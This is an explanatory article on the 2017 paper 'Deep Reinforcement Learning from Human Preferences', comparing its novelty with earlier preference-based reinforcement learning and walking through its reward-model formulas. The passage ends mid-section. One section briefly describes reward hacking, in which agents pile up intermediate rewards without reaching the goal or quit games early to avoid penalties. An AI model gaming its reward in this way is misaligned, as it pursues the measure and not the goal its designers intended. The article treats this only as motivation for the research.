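# What was technically new in deep reinforcement learning from human preferences in 2017

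## What did the 2017 paper set out to do, and what would count as new?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a way of training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour instead of on a score that a programmer wrote. Most people who have heard of it know it from the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI used it in the second phase of the model's training, according to the announcement of the 2024 Turing Award (ACM, 2025). One of the best-known early papers on the method is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, from June 2017. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents to play Atari video games and control simulated robots without showing them the game score or any other numerical measure of success. Instead, people watched pairs of video clips of the agents' behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip, and the agents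 learned from those choices.

Sources disagree about the paper's place in history. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it the work "introducing RLHF". A biography by NIST (2024), the US national standards institute, credits Christiano with having "pioneered work on" the method, and Axios, in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), describes Christiano's contribution as foundational. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, place the origin in preference-based reinforcement learning, which replaces a numerical reward with comparisons between behaviours and which two research groups introduced independently in 2011. They trace the name RLHF to publications from 2021 and 2022.

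Christiano and colleagues claimed less for their 2017 paper than some of its admirers do. They wrote that the "basic approach" of learning a reward from human feedback and then optimising it "has been considered previously". They described their "key contribution" as making human feedback work at the scale of deep reinforcement learning, with agents that learned far more complicated behaviour than in any earlier study. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), likewise says that others had explored human feedback and that "we've scaled up the approach". Whether the paper introduced RLHF depends on what one accepts as new.

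### The authors and the two texts

Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind. The sixth author, Tom Brown, did the work at OpenAI, but the published paper lists him under Google Brain, a Google research group. DeepMind announced the results on 12 June 2017, and OpenAI followed a day later.

The paper exists as a preprint on arXiv, an open archive for research papers, and as a conference version in the proceedings of NeurIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning meeting then called NIPS. The two differ in wording and sometimes in substance, so it matters which one a quotation comes from. For example, Christiano and colleagues wrote "considered previously" in the preprint and "explored in the past" in the conference version. Only the preprint has a numbered list of aims. In both versions, Christiano and colleagues say that people had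 to judge less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, while in the abstract on the conference's website they give about 0.1%.

### Reinforcement learning as it stood in 2017

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then changes and returns a number, the reward, which measures how good the result was. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the resulting sequence of observations and actions is a trajectory.

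Lambert illustrates the terms with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The observation is the current temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is nearly random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, the policy learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, because this earns more reward.

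What the agent tries to maximise is not the next reward but the expected value of a sum over the whole trajectory,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the room reads 65, 67, 69 and 70 degrees on four successive steps. The rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and with γ = 0.9 the sum is 0.81 + 0.729, or about 1.54. A policy that got the room warm one step sooner would earn about 2.44, so learning pushes the thermostat towards it. Nobody tells the agent which action was the right one. The reward is its only learning signal, and the consequences of an action may show up only many steps afterwards.

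Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks with many layers inside this scheme, typically to represent the policy or to estimate future reward. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arulkumaran, Deisenroth and colleagues, 2017) described the field as it stood two months after the preprint appeared. Earlier methods had worked only on fairly low-dimensional problems, where a few numbers describe the situation, but neural networks could work from raw images. The survey highlighted two successes. A DeepMind program learned to play a range of Atari games at a superhuman level from the pixels on the screen, and AlphaGo defeated a human world champion at the board game Go.

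Both of those systems had a clear measure of success to learn from: the score in a video game or the winner in a game of Go. They also needed a lot of practice. Christiano and colleagues describe systems that require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A computer can easily supply the reward for that much practice, but it would take a person a great deal of time.

### The two benchmarks

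The experiments used two families of standard tasks. One came from the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets programs play games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. By 2017 the environment had become a standard testbed for deep reinforcement learning because, as Arulkumaran and colleagues explain, its games vary widely in genre, appearance and difficulty. Christiano and colleagues used the same seven games as DeepMind's first Atari paper in 2013: BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

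The authors chose eight simulated robotics tasks built on MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed bodies move under forces. The tasks include making a hopping robot travel to the right, bringing the tip of an arm close to a target, and keeping a pole upright on a cart. The rewards are simple formulas, at most quadratic in quantities such as distance, position and velocity. The authors included the pole-balancing task for comparison because they considered it representative of the complexity of tasks in earlier work.

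The method was meant for tasks without a reward, but the authors tested it on tasks that have one so that they could measure how well it worked. They could hide the benchmark's own score, the true reward, from the agent, train the agent on human choices alone, and then use the true reward to evaluate the result. They could also compare this result with that of ordinary reinforcement learning on the same task.

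"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" withheld the reward from the agent and also removed clues to it from the tasks. Atari games show the score on the screen, so the paper blacked it out, along with the enemy ship count in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. Many environments also end an attempt when the robot falls over or the player dies, which is enough for an agent to infer that falling and dying are bad. In the robotics tasks, the paper replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about like everything else, and in the Atari games it hid lost lives and game endings from the agent. It also dropped a penalty on large motor forces, because a person watching a video cannot see forces. These changes made the tasks slightly different from the published benchmarks, so the fair comparison for each score is the paper's own run with the true reward, not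 a figure from another paper.

### Why a reward can be hard to write down

Outside games, someone has to supply the reward. The paper's examples are a robot that cleans a table and one that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and it is not obvious which combination of camera pixels and joint angles means "clean". A designer can write a simpler reward that roughly tracks the goal, but the agent will optimise that reward rather than the goal. Researchers call this reward hacking. Kaufmann and colleagues collect examples, including agents that accumulate intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal and agents that leave a game early to escape negative rewards. Rewarding only final success avoids some of these problems but gives the agent very little to learn from, and adding intermediate rewards to guide it brings the problems back.

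The 2017 paper was motivated partly by safety. OpenAI and DeepMind both presented the work as a product of their safety teams, and OpenAI opened its announcement by arguing that getting a complex goal slightly wrong can lead to undesirable and even dangerous behaviour.

The announcement also has a small worked case, a backflip by the hopping robot. Writing a reward for it by hand took the team two hours. The formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by

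1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor effort + 0.05 × backward sliding speed,

and someone had to pick each term and each weight. It did produce a backflip, though OpenAI judged the result a lot less elegant than the flip learned from human choices. The case cuts both ways. In the preprint, Christiano and colleagues say it is unclear how one would hand-engineer a reward for behaviours such as the backflip, and this is too strong, given that the team had done it in an afternoon. What the example supports is a more modest claim, that writing a reward can be slow and the result clumsy even for a behaviour that anyone can recognise at a glance.

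### What the authors wanted from a solution

When a task has no reward function but a person can demonstrate it, a program can imitate the demonstration or infer from it what the person was trying to achieve (inverse reinforcement learning). Neither method helps when no person can do the task, as with a robot that has many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. A person could instead watch the agent and give out the rewards directly, but this takes too much human time when the agent needs thousands of hours of experience. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated that the amount of human feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude.

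The preprint sets out four aims. The method should work for tasks in which a person can recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it. Few people, for example, could steer a one-legged robot through a backflip joint by joint. People without expertise should be able to teach the agent; DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), refers to "humans with no technical experience". The method should scale to large problems, which in 2017 meant those that deep reinforcement learning had recently made tractable. Finally, it should take little of the teacher's time.

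These aims are hard to meet together. Large problems need neural networks, which usually need a lot of data, and here the data are human judgements. An expert might give more informative answers than a novice, but expert time costs more. The authors' case rests on meeting all the aims at once, since a method that met only one would not have been remarkable.

An agent starts by acting at random in a game or simulation. From time to time, the system shows a person two clips of the agent's behaviour side by side, and the person says which is better, that they are equally good, or that it is impossible to tell. A second neural network, the reward model (the paper calls it a reward predictor), learns to assign a reward to each moment of behaviour so that the preferred clips have higher totals. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning on these estimated rewards. These processes run at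 the same time, so as the agent improves, people judge its newer behaviour, the reward model adjusts, and the agent trains on the updated rewards.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" evaluates its benchmark results using the hidden true reward. Some behaviours, such as doing a backflip or driving level with the other cars in Enduro instead of passing them, had no ready-made reward, so the authors could only publish videos and let viewers judge.

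### Four kinds of novelty

Researchers use "new" for different kinds of achievement, and much of the disagreement over the 2017 paper comes from treating them as the same. It helps to separate four kinds, each of which has an example in other reinforcement learning work.

Conceptual novelty is a new idea of what to learn or what to ask. In the early 1980s, Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton began to formulate reinforcement learning as the general problem of an agent trying to maximise its long-run reward in a world it does not know. According to ACM, the mathematics of such decisions already existed, but the standard theory assumed that the agent knew everything about its environment. Barto and Sutton changed the problem by dropping that assumption. The 2017 paper's claim to conceptual novelty would fail if someone had already proposed learning a reward from people's comparisons and training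 an agent on it.

Algorithmic novelty means a procedure that nobody had written down before. Barto and Sutton's temporal difference learning is a clear example. It corrects a program's prediction of future reward after every step, rather than at the end of an attempt, by comparing the old prediction with the reward just received plus the prediction from the new position. Researchers can test a claim of algorithmic novelty by looking for the same steps in earlier papers. It also helps to check whether the steps matter, using an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures what changes.

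Engineering novelty means making known parts work together at a new scale. AlphaGo combined a traditional search through possible moves with neural networks trained partly on labelled examples and partly by reinforcement learning. These techniques were already known in outline, but it was difficult to get the combination to play Go at the level of a world champion. Engineering claims are the hardest to check from a published paper, because papers seldom report failed attempts. If the known parts would have worked at the larger scale unchanged, there was little engineering to do.

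Evidential novelty means showing for the first time that something works. According to Arulkumaran and colleagues, the DeepMind program that learned Atari games from pixels was the first convincing demonstration that an agent could learn from raw, high-dimensional observations guided only by a reward signal. The strength of such a demonstration depends on how many tasks and repeated runs it includes and what the results are compared with.

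One piece of work can be new in more than one way. The Atari program, for example, also included algorithmic fixes for the instability of neural networks in reinforcement learning. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" likewise makes two separate claims about scale. The first, that the work confronted "the challenges involved in scaling it up to modern deep RL", is about engineering. The second, that it provided "the first evidence" that such techniques can scale economically to state-of-the-art systems, is about evidence and, because of the word "economically", partly about cost.

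## What could preference-based reinforcement learning already do by 2016?

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as two papers from a group at Université Paris-Sud, published in 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking people questions closely follows a 2012 paper from Oregon State University. Together with the Paris group's first paper, from 2011, and a 2016 paper from TU Darmstadt, these three papers contain most of the parts of the 2017 method. The experiments in these papers involved much smaller problems, such as balancing a pole or crossing a grid of 25 squares. In most of the experiments, a program answered the questions instead of a person.

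### Ranking whole trajectories

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), wanted to train swarms of small robots. A designer may know what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot should do, so nobody can write a reward for a single robot or demonstrate its part. Simulation is of limited help because it becomes computationally demanding as the swarm grows, and cheap robots differ from one another. The method assumed only that an expert could watch two behaviours and tell which was better.

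The method repeats four steps. The robot carries out a policy, and the expert ranks the result against earlier ones. The system then fits an estimate of how good a policy is to all the rankings so far. It searches for policies that score well on this estimate and selects one for the robot to carry out next.

With only a few dozen rankings to learn from, the estimate needs a compact description of what the robot did. The method builds this description from the robot's log of sensor and motor values rather than from the weights of the neural network that controls it, because a tiny change in a weight can make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and end up somewhere else. A clustering algorithm goes through the log one reading at a time, adding each reading to an existing cluster if one is close enough and starting a new cluster otherwise. Each cluster stands for a kind of situation,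 such as driving forward with a wall on the left, and a trajectory becomes a list of the fractions of time the robot spent in each.

The estimate is a weighted sum of these fractions,

J(u) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where uᵢ is the fraction of time in situation i and wᵢ is its learned weight. A standard ranking algorithm looks for weights that put each preferred trajectory ahead of the other by a clear margin, and pays a penalty for every ranking that it fails to satisfy. Suppose the weights are −1 for open floor, 0.5 for following a wall and 2 for being near the target. A robot that divides its time 60/30/10 between them scores −0.25, and one that divides it 20/30/50 scores 0.95. Giving the robot a reward of −1, 0.5 or 2 at every step and averaging over the trajectory would produce the same numbers. The estimate therefore amounts to a simple reward model learned from comparisons, although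 the authors did not present it that way in 2011.

The system searched for a new policy with an evolution strategy, a form of trial and error on the 121 weights of the robot's neural network. It made seven random variations of the current best weights, ran each one, and scored the resulting logs. The score was the estimate J plus a bonus for behaviour unlike anything the expert had seen. In the maze experiment, the system ran ten rounds of this search between questions to the expert.

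The maze was hard because the robot's infrared sensors reached only 6 cm, so all places far from a wall looked alike. On average, the robot reached the far end after 39 demonstrations. It took 140 when the rankings guided the evolution directly, without the learned estimate. On another task, in which two robots had to explore an arena together, learning with the estimate took about a tenth as many calls to the expert. In the maze, an estimate fitted to the network's weights instead of to the clusters did not reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

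These experiments all ran in a simulator to make the results reproducible, and a program, rather than a person, selected whichever robot came closer to the target or reached it sooner. The method was meant to work without a simulator and did not depend on one, but the published evidence came from simulation.

Weiwei Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues published another preference-based method in the same year, which ranked the actions available in a given state. It is less similar to the method in the 2017 paper. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli point out in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012) that it did not explicitly interact with an expert and relied on knowledge of the reward.

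### Choosing what to show next

Thirty-nine demonstrations of up to 2,000 steps each would be a lot for a person to watch. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) kept the clusters and the weighted sum but changed how the system chooses the next policy to show. The expert now compared each new trajectory only with the best one so far, giving a single yes-or-no answer per demonstration.

After a handful of such answers, many different sets of weights fit them equally well. The 2011 method picked one set and relied on the separate bonus for novelty. In APRIL, the choice depends on the whole range of weights that fit, through a quantity called the expected utility of selection:

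EUS(new) = the average, over all weights w that fit the answers, of max(J of the new trajectory, J of the best so far).

The rule takes the maximum because the expert keeps the better of the two trajectories. Suppose three sets of weights are equally plausible, and the best trajectory so far scores 0.5 on all three. A new trajectory that also scores 0.5 on all three has an expected utility of selection of 0.5. One that scores 1, 0.5 and 0 has the same average score, but the maxima are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so its expected utility of selection is about 0.67. The rule favours the trajectory with the more uncertain score because a bad outcome uses up only one comparison. Averaging over every possible set of weights would take too long, so APRIL fits two sets, one for each answer the expert could give, and combines them.

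APRIL was tested on two standard problems. In the mountain car problem, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In the cancer treatment problem, the policy sets drug doses over a simulated year of treatment, based on tumour size and the toxicity so far. The policies were neural networks with 37 and 397 weights. A program again took the expert's place, and in the cancer problem it rated the treatment that ended with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity as best.

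Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which receives much more information because it starts from an expert's demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning needed two iterations on the cancer problem and seven on the mountain car. APRIL caught up after 15 comparisons on both problems, on average over 101 runs. They concluded that a couple of dozen yes-or-no answers could be enough to reach state-of-the-art results.

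Two assumptions helped keep this number low. APRIL did not model the expert's mistakes, and the program that answered its questions made none. The learned utility was also linear, which leaves little to learn when a trajectory is represented only as a histogram of situations. The 2011 and 2012 papers both end by noting a weakness in ranking whole trajectories, which is that an expert may like or dislike only a fragment of what the robot did. Both propose learning preferences over fragments as future work.

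### Short clips from a shared start

In Wilson and colleagues' method, an expert sees two short runs by different policies, both starting from the same state, and indicates which is more like the desired behaviour. Most of the clips lasted 10 or 20 steps. On a bicycle-balancing task they lasted 300 steps, but the simulator's steps are so short that this is only a few seconds of riding. They argued that pairs of short clips are intuitive and manageable to judge, while the Paris group's method needed trajectories long enough to show how a policy spends its time.

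What the method learned from the answers was a policy, not a reward. Wilson and colleagues assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip that is closer to what this policy would have done from the same starting state. Let d(A) be the expected distance between clip A and the target policy's own run, added up over the steps. The probability that the expert prefers A to B is then

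P(A preferred to B) = Φ((d(B) − d(A)) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ describes how error-prone the expert is. If both clips are equally far from the target, the probability is one half. With σ = 1, it rises to about 84% when B is one unit further away than A, and to about 98% when B is two units further away. The expert can therefore make mistakes, mostly on close calls.

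The method turns all the expert's answers into a posterior, a probability distribution over the parameters of the target policy. This distribution has no simple formula, so a sampling algorithm draws many policies from it, and the agent adopts the most probable one. The agent never practises the task to increase a reward, so the method has no reinforcement learning step in the usual sense.

Wilson and colleagues tried two rules for selecting questions. The first draws two policies from the posterior and asks about them only if their clips differ enough. It was a forerunner of the disagreement-based querying of 2017. The second looks for the pair of clips whose answer should change the posterior most. On the mountain car, 50 questions chosen by the second rule did as well as more than 500 random ones. At the other extreme, the rules made little difference on the acrobot, a two-link robot that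 has to swing itself into a handstand, where 25 random questions were enough.

The expert was again a program. It had access to a good hand-designed policy and answered with random errors that followed the formula above. The learner assumed the same formula, so the test conditions were about as favourable to it as possible. The test could not show how the learner would perform with people whose judgements follow a different pattern.

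The short-clip method also needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and someone has to specify which starting states are worth showing. The bicycle experiment used only positions close to balance, because from most others no policy can prevent a fall, and all the clips look much the same. In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues objected that choosing these states takes considerable expertise about the problem, but conceded that their own long demonstrations made ranking errors more likely. Christiano and colleagues later cut their clips out of the agent's ordinary trajectories, which removed the need to reset the simulator, but their raters had to compare clips that generally began in different situations.

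### Real people and their mistakes

In *Interactive Robot Education* (2013), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag of the Paris group tried preference learning on a physical robot with people as judges. They used an e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It had to drive up to a second, stationary robot whose lights were on, a first step towards robots that dock with each other. The e-puck followed a policy for 80 time steps. The expert then activated its front sensors if the attempt was better than the best so far, or its back sensors if it was worse, and put it back at the start.

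In all five runs, five answers from the expert were enough for the robot to find a policy that reached the goal. In one run, the expert mistakenly preferred an attempt that spent much less time at the goal. This raised the learned weight of having nothing in sight and made the robot's behavior worse, but the system recovered one iteration later.

The experts were the authors, who had also simplified the problem a good deal. They reduced each 52-by-39-pixel camera image to one of 16 states, so the learning system never worked with the pixels. Fifteen of the states combined five distances to the target with three directions, and the last meant that nothing was in sight. The authors also supplied a transition matrix, a table of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The experiment is good evidence that a few human answers could train a real robot, but weak evidence about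 people who did not design the system.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag changed the algorithm after working with people. *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, their companion paper on the same robot, reports that APRIL's assumption of error-free preferences hardly held in practice. Sometimes an attempt was also neither better nor worse than the previous best because both were equally unsuitable, so they added a third answer for this case. The raters in 2017 could likewise call two clips equally good.

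The new model of human error works as follows. Let z be the true difference in utility between two trajectories, and let δ be a threshold for the expert's competence. When the difference is larger than δ, the expert always answers correctly. Below it, the chance of a correct answer falls steadily, to one half when z is zero. Nobody knows δ, so the model averages over all values between 0 and a chosen maximum M, which gives

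P(first preferred) = ½ + (z / 2M) × (1 + ln(M / |z|))

for differences up to M. With M = 1, the expert correctly ranks a pair that differs by 0.1 about 67% of the time and a pair that differs by 0.5 about 92% of the time, and makes no mistakes when the difference is 1 or more. Christiano and colleagues made a different assumption about large differences, namely that people keep a constant rate of error however obvious the answer is.

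In the 2013 work, Akrour and colleagues also noted that when each feature is the time spent in one state, its learned weight can serve as the reward for that state, and ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can then find the policy. Learning a reward from comparisons and optimising it was therefore an established procedure four years before the 2017 paper, at least for small sets of states. In *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (2024), Akrour grouped Programming by Feedback with the 2017 method as approaches that learn rewards from preferences and then apply reinforcement learning.

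### How few comparisons, and why

*Programming by Feedback* combined these parts. The person compares each new demonstration with the best earlier one, from memory. The system keeps a posterior over the weights of a linear utility, uses the 2013 error model to account for the person's mistakes, and chooses the next demonstration by its expected utility of selection. Akrour and colleagues found the policy with whichever standard algorithm suited the problem.

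By 2016, preference-based reinforcement learning could learn some tasks from few comparisons. Balancing a pole on a cart took two on average, and balancing a bicycle took 15 when the simulated user made few mistakes. Learning a good policy in a 25-square grid took 30. The humanoid robot Nao learned to reach a target posture, such as a raised hand, after 10 comparisons when the problem had 13 states and after 24 when it had 20 states.

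Two yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most four cases, so they cannot alone have specified how to balance a pole. Most of the solution was in place before the first question. Only nine features described each demonstration, each a bump centred on one combination of the pole's angle and speed, and one bump lay close to the upright position. The system had also used 33,000 random samples to estimate how the cart and pole move. It only had to learn which part of this small space the user liked, and the bump nearest to balance received the highest weight.

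The grid took longer, although it looks like the easier problem. Akrour and colleagues attributed this to describing each demonstration by the time spent in each of the 25 squares. This description leaves out which squares are next to each other, so an answer about one square reveals little about its neighbours. Their counts depend on the representation at least as much as on the learning algorithm, and a low count on one problem does not predict a low count on another.

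A program supplied the answers for the pole, the bicycle and the grid. For the pole, it preferred the longer demonstration, except when it simulated a mistake. Akrour and colleagues labelled the Nao experiment "Training in-situ" on their conference poster and noted there that "all experts (and us) made mistakes", which suggests that people, including the researchers, supplied the answers in that experiment. They did not report in the paper who the judges were or how many took part.

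The grid experiment varied both the simulated user's actual error level and the error level that the algorithm assumed. When the algorithm underestimated the user's competence, the user made more mistakes, even though that competence had not changed. The algorithm learned more slowly from answers it treated as unreliable, so it kept presenting poor demonstrations for longer, and these are hard to tell apart. This effect would have been hard to isolate with real people.

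In his 2024 talk, Akrour acknowledged that research in the field had mostly used simulated users. He considered this understandable because it makes experiments reproducible, but said that little is known about how well simulated users' judgements match those of real people.

Another line of research had relied on people from the start. TAMER, a framework that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, learns from ratings instead of comparisons. A person watches the agent and gives positive or negative feedback as it acts. TAMER learns a reward function from this feedback, spreading each rating over the agent's last few actions because people need a moment to react. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that TAMER learned a reward from actual human feedback, but said their own tasks were harder, since TAMER's agents could learn the desired behavior relatively quickly.

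### Reinforcement learning without a model

Most of these methods needed some knowledge of how the environment works. Wilson and colleagues used a simulator to compare policies, and *Programming by Feedback* estimated a transition model on every task except the bicycle, where it used an existing simulator. An accurate model is often unavailable and hard to learn. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann set out to remove this requirement in *Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

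Their method is a four-step cycle:

1. Estimate the expert's utility from all the comparisons so far.
2. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning on that estimate.
3. Collect new trajectories with the improved policy.
4. Request new preferences about the most promising of them.

In the first step, the system learns a reward for each state as a weighted sum of features. On tasks with continuous states, each feature measures how close the agent is to one of several hundred reference states from its own experience. Wirth and colleagues tried two ways of finding the weights. The first, a Bayesian method, samples many sets of weights and so also estimates the uncertainty. Its formula includes a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises with the difference in utility between two trajectories. The 2017 paper uses the same kind of curve to link rewards to preferences. The second, a linear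 program, is a much simpler calculation that finds a single set of weights.

In the second step, the system reuses old experience by storing every transition it has observed (a state, an action and the state that followed). Whenever the estimated reward changes, it recalculates the rewards of the stored transitions and, from them, the long-run value of each action. It then shifts the policy towards the better actions but limits how far the policy can move in one update. Because the policy changes slowly, it keeps producing varied trajectories, which make for informative comparisons. Trust region policy optimization, one of the two reinforcement learning algorithms in the 2017 paper, also limits the size of each policy change.

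Wirth and colleagues asked the expert for two comparisons in the first iteration and one in each later iteration, over 15 to 40 iterations depending on the task. Each iteration also added ten new trajectories, most of which the expert never had to judge. On the acrobot, the median policy after 15 iterations reached its goal in about 211 steps, compared with 385 for an earlier preference-based method under the same conditions. On the 25-square grid, their method did better than *Programming by Feedback*.

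The simple calculation, a linear program, compared well with the Bayesian one. It performed well on every task and took less than a tenth of a second, while the Bayesian sampling took between 80 and 150 seconds. Wirth and colleagues concluded that complex, directed exploration might be unnecessary if the policy explores enough at random. They had an estimate of uncertainty but left its use for exploration to future work.

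In these experiments, a program gave all the answers without errors, based on the true reward. Noisy preferences were to be studied later. Several settings were tuned by hand on the tasks themselves. On the acrobot, a random policy rarely reaches the goal within 500 steps, so every run was set up to produce a preference in the first three iterations.

An earlier preference-based method, the evolution strategy of 2011, also worked without a model, since it only ran each variation and scored the log. But it changed a network's weights at random and kept what worked, so it made no use of most of what happened during each run. Wirth and colleagues combined a learned reward with reinforcement learning proper, which improves a policy from individual transitions. This is much closer to what Christiano and colleagues did a year later.

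### Was the 2017 account of these papers fair?

Christiano and colleagues wrote that the Paris group could assume a reward "linear in the expectations of hand-coded features". Both papers they discuss do assume linearity. *Programming by Feedback* also used hand-coded features, nine of them, for its pole-balancing task, but APRIL built its features by clustering sensor and motor data, a representation that the paper says "does not require any domain knowledge".

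That statement is somewhat generous. In the cancer problem, the clustered data were tumour size and toxicity, the same quantities the expert cared about. Someone also has to choose how similar two readings must be to share a cluster. More importantly, the approach does not extend to images. According to the 2011 paper, the number of clusters grows exponentially with the precision and with the underlying dimension of the sensor data. An Atari screen has thousands of pixels, and two screens that differ in many of them can mean the same thing to a player. The 2017 paper got a detail of APRIL wrong, but its broader contrast is correct, because its reward model learned its own features from images and APRIL's could not have.

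Christiano and colleagues describe the work of Wilson and colleagues accurately on the main points. They noted that the answers were synthetic, that the method searched for an unknown target policy instead of running reinforcement learning, and that it was unclear whether it could work with real people. They also said their own clip comparisons were very similar to the earlier ones, apart from the shared starting state. "Hand-coded features" is again a little harsh, because in the acrobot and pole tasks the features were just the robot's state variables.

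The account's omissions are a larger problem. Wirth and colleagues appear only in a list of ten related papers, although their cycle of estimating a reward, improving the policy, collecting behaviour and asking for more preferences is arguably the closest match to the 2017 procedure. The account does not mention the e-puck experiments. For earlier work with actual human feedback, Christiano and colleagues discussed TAMER and similar methods, whose algorithms they described as less similar to their own. The Paris group had already trained an agent from real people's comparisons, using a handful of answers from its own members, but a reader of this account could conclude that nobody had done so.

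The table lists seven parts of the 2017 approach and where they appeared earlier. It covers only the works discussed here, so a "no" means none of them had that part.

| Part of the approach | Before 2017? | Earlier form |
|---|---|---|
| Loop of acting, asking, fitting and improving | Yes | Akrour and colleagues, 2011 |
| Questions about short clips | Yes | Wilson and colleagues, 2012, with both clips starting from the same state |
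| Model of the expert's mistakes | Yes | Wilson and colleagues, 2012; Akrour and colleagues, 2013 |
| Estimate of uncertainty | Yes | Over policies in Wilson and colleagues, 2012; over utilities in Akrour and colleagues, 2014, and Wirth and colleagues, 2016 |
| Learning without a model of the environment | Yes | By evolution in Akrour and colleagues, 2011; by reinforcement learning in Wirth and colleagues, 2016 |
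| Answers from real people | Yes, on a small scale | Ratings in TAMER; comparisons by the authors themselves in Akrour and colleagues, 2013 |
| Learning from raw images | No | The e-puck had a camera, but Akrour and colleagues reduced its images to 16 states by hand |

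## How did the 2017 method learn a reward from comparisons?

Suppose an agent is learning Breakout, the game in which a paddle bounces a ball up at a wall of coloured blocks. The system takes two clips from the agent's play, each 25 time steps (about 1.7 seconds) long, and shows them to a person side by side. In the left clip the ball breaks two blocks, while in the right clip the paddle misses the ball. The person presses the left arrow key to choose the left clip, and the system stores both clips with the answer.

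Most of the people comparing clips were contractors, whose instructions told them to "select the one in which better things happen". They clicked "tie" if the clips looked about the same and "can't tell" if they couldn't understand what was happening. Christiano and colleagues discarded the "can't tell" answers and trained on the rest, recording each as a pair of weights: (1, 0) for the left clip, (0, 1) for the right and (½, ½) for a tie.

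A person's answer to a comparison isn't a number, but the agent needs a numerical reward at every time step. The method connects the two with a formula for how likely a person is to give each answer.

### From answers to rewards

Adding up the reward model's estimates over each clip gives two totals, R₁ and R₂. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

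If the Breakout clips have totals of 2 and 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.731. Equal totals give one half, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the gap matters, so totals of 12 and 11 would also give 0.731. Christiano and colleagues compared this to chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The totals are plain sums with no discount factor, which in effect assumes that people don't care when in the clip something good happens. Christiano and colleagues noted that discounting would also have been reasonable.

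To fit the reward model, they minimised the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly predicted probabilities match what happened:

loss = − Σ [ μ₁ ln P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ ln P(clip 2 preferred) ]

The sum runs over all stored comparisons, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the two weights of the recorded answer. With a prediction of 0.731, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the person chose clip 1 and 1.31 if the person chose clip 2. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss, which raises the preferred clip's total relative to the other's. A tie adds least when the totals are equal (0.69, against 0.81 for totals of 2 and 1), so training on ties brings the totals closer together.

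People compare whole clips rather than label individual time steps, so their answer about the Breakout clip does not mark when the blocks broke. The network can still identify that moment because, over many comparisons, frames with breaking blocks appear mostly in preferred clips, while frames of the ball drifting through empty space appear in both preferred and rejected clips.

### Allowing for slips

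People sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, and the formula doesn't account for this. When the totals differ by 10, the formula gives an answer favoring the lower total a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and such an answer adds 10 to the loss. That is as much as 32 correct answers add in the example above, so a single mistake could distort the rewards considerably.

Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time:

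P(corrected) = 0.9 × P + 0.05

The correction changes the prediction of 0.731 to 0.708. For a gap of 10, it raises the probability of the contrary answer to just over 0.05 and lowers that answer's loss from 10 to about 3. No answer can have a loss above −ln 0.05, which is about 3.0. Under the plain formula, widening the gap from 10 to 11 raises the loss of the contrary answer from 10 to 11, so an answer given by mistake keeps pushing training to narrow the gap. Under the corrected formula, the loss stays at about 3, so the mistake has almost no influence on the fit.

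Kaufmann and colleagues compare the 10% correction to Huber's contamination model, a standard idea in statistics in which most of the data follow the assumed distribution and a small share do not. The correction was therefore borrowed, or at least familiar. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that its modifications helped in early experiments, but its published ablations do not include a run without the correction, so the correction's contribution is unknown.

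### The networks

For the simulated robots, the reward model was small even by 2017 standards, with two layers of 64 units each. It took the robot's observation and action as inputs.

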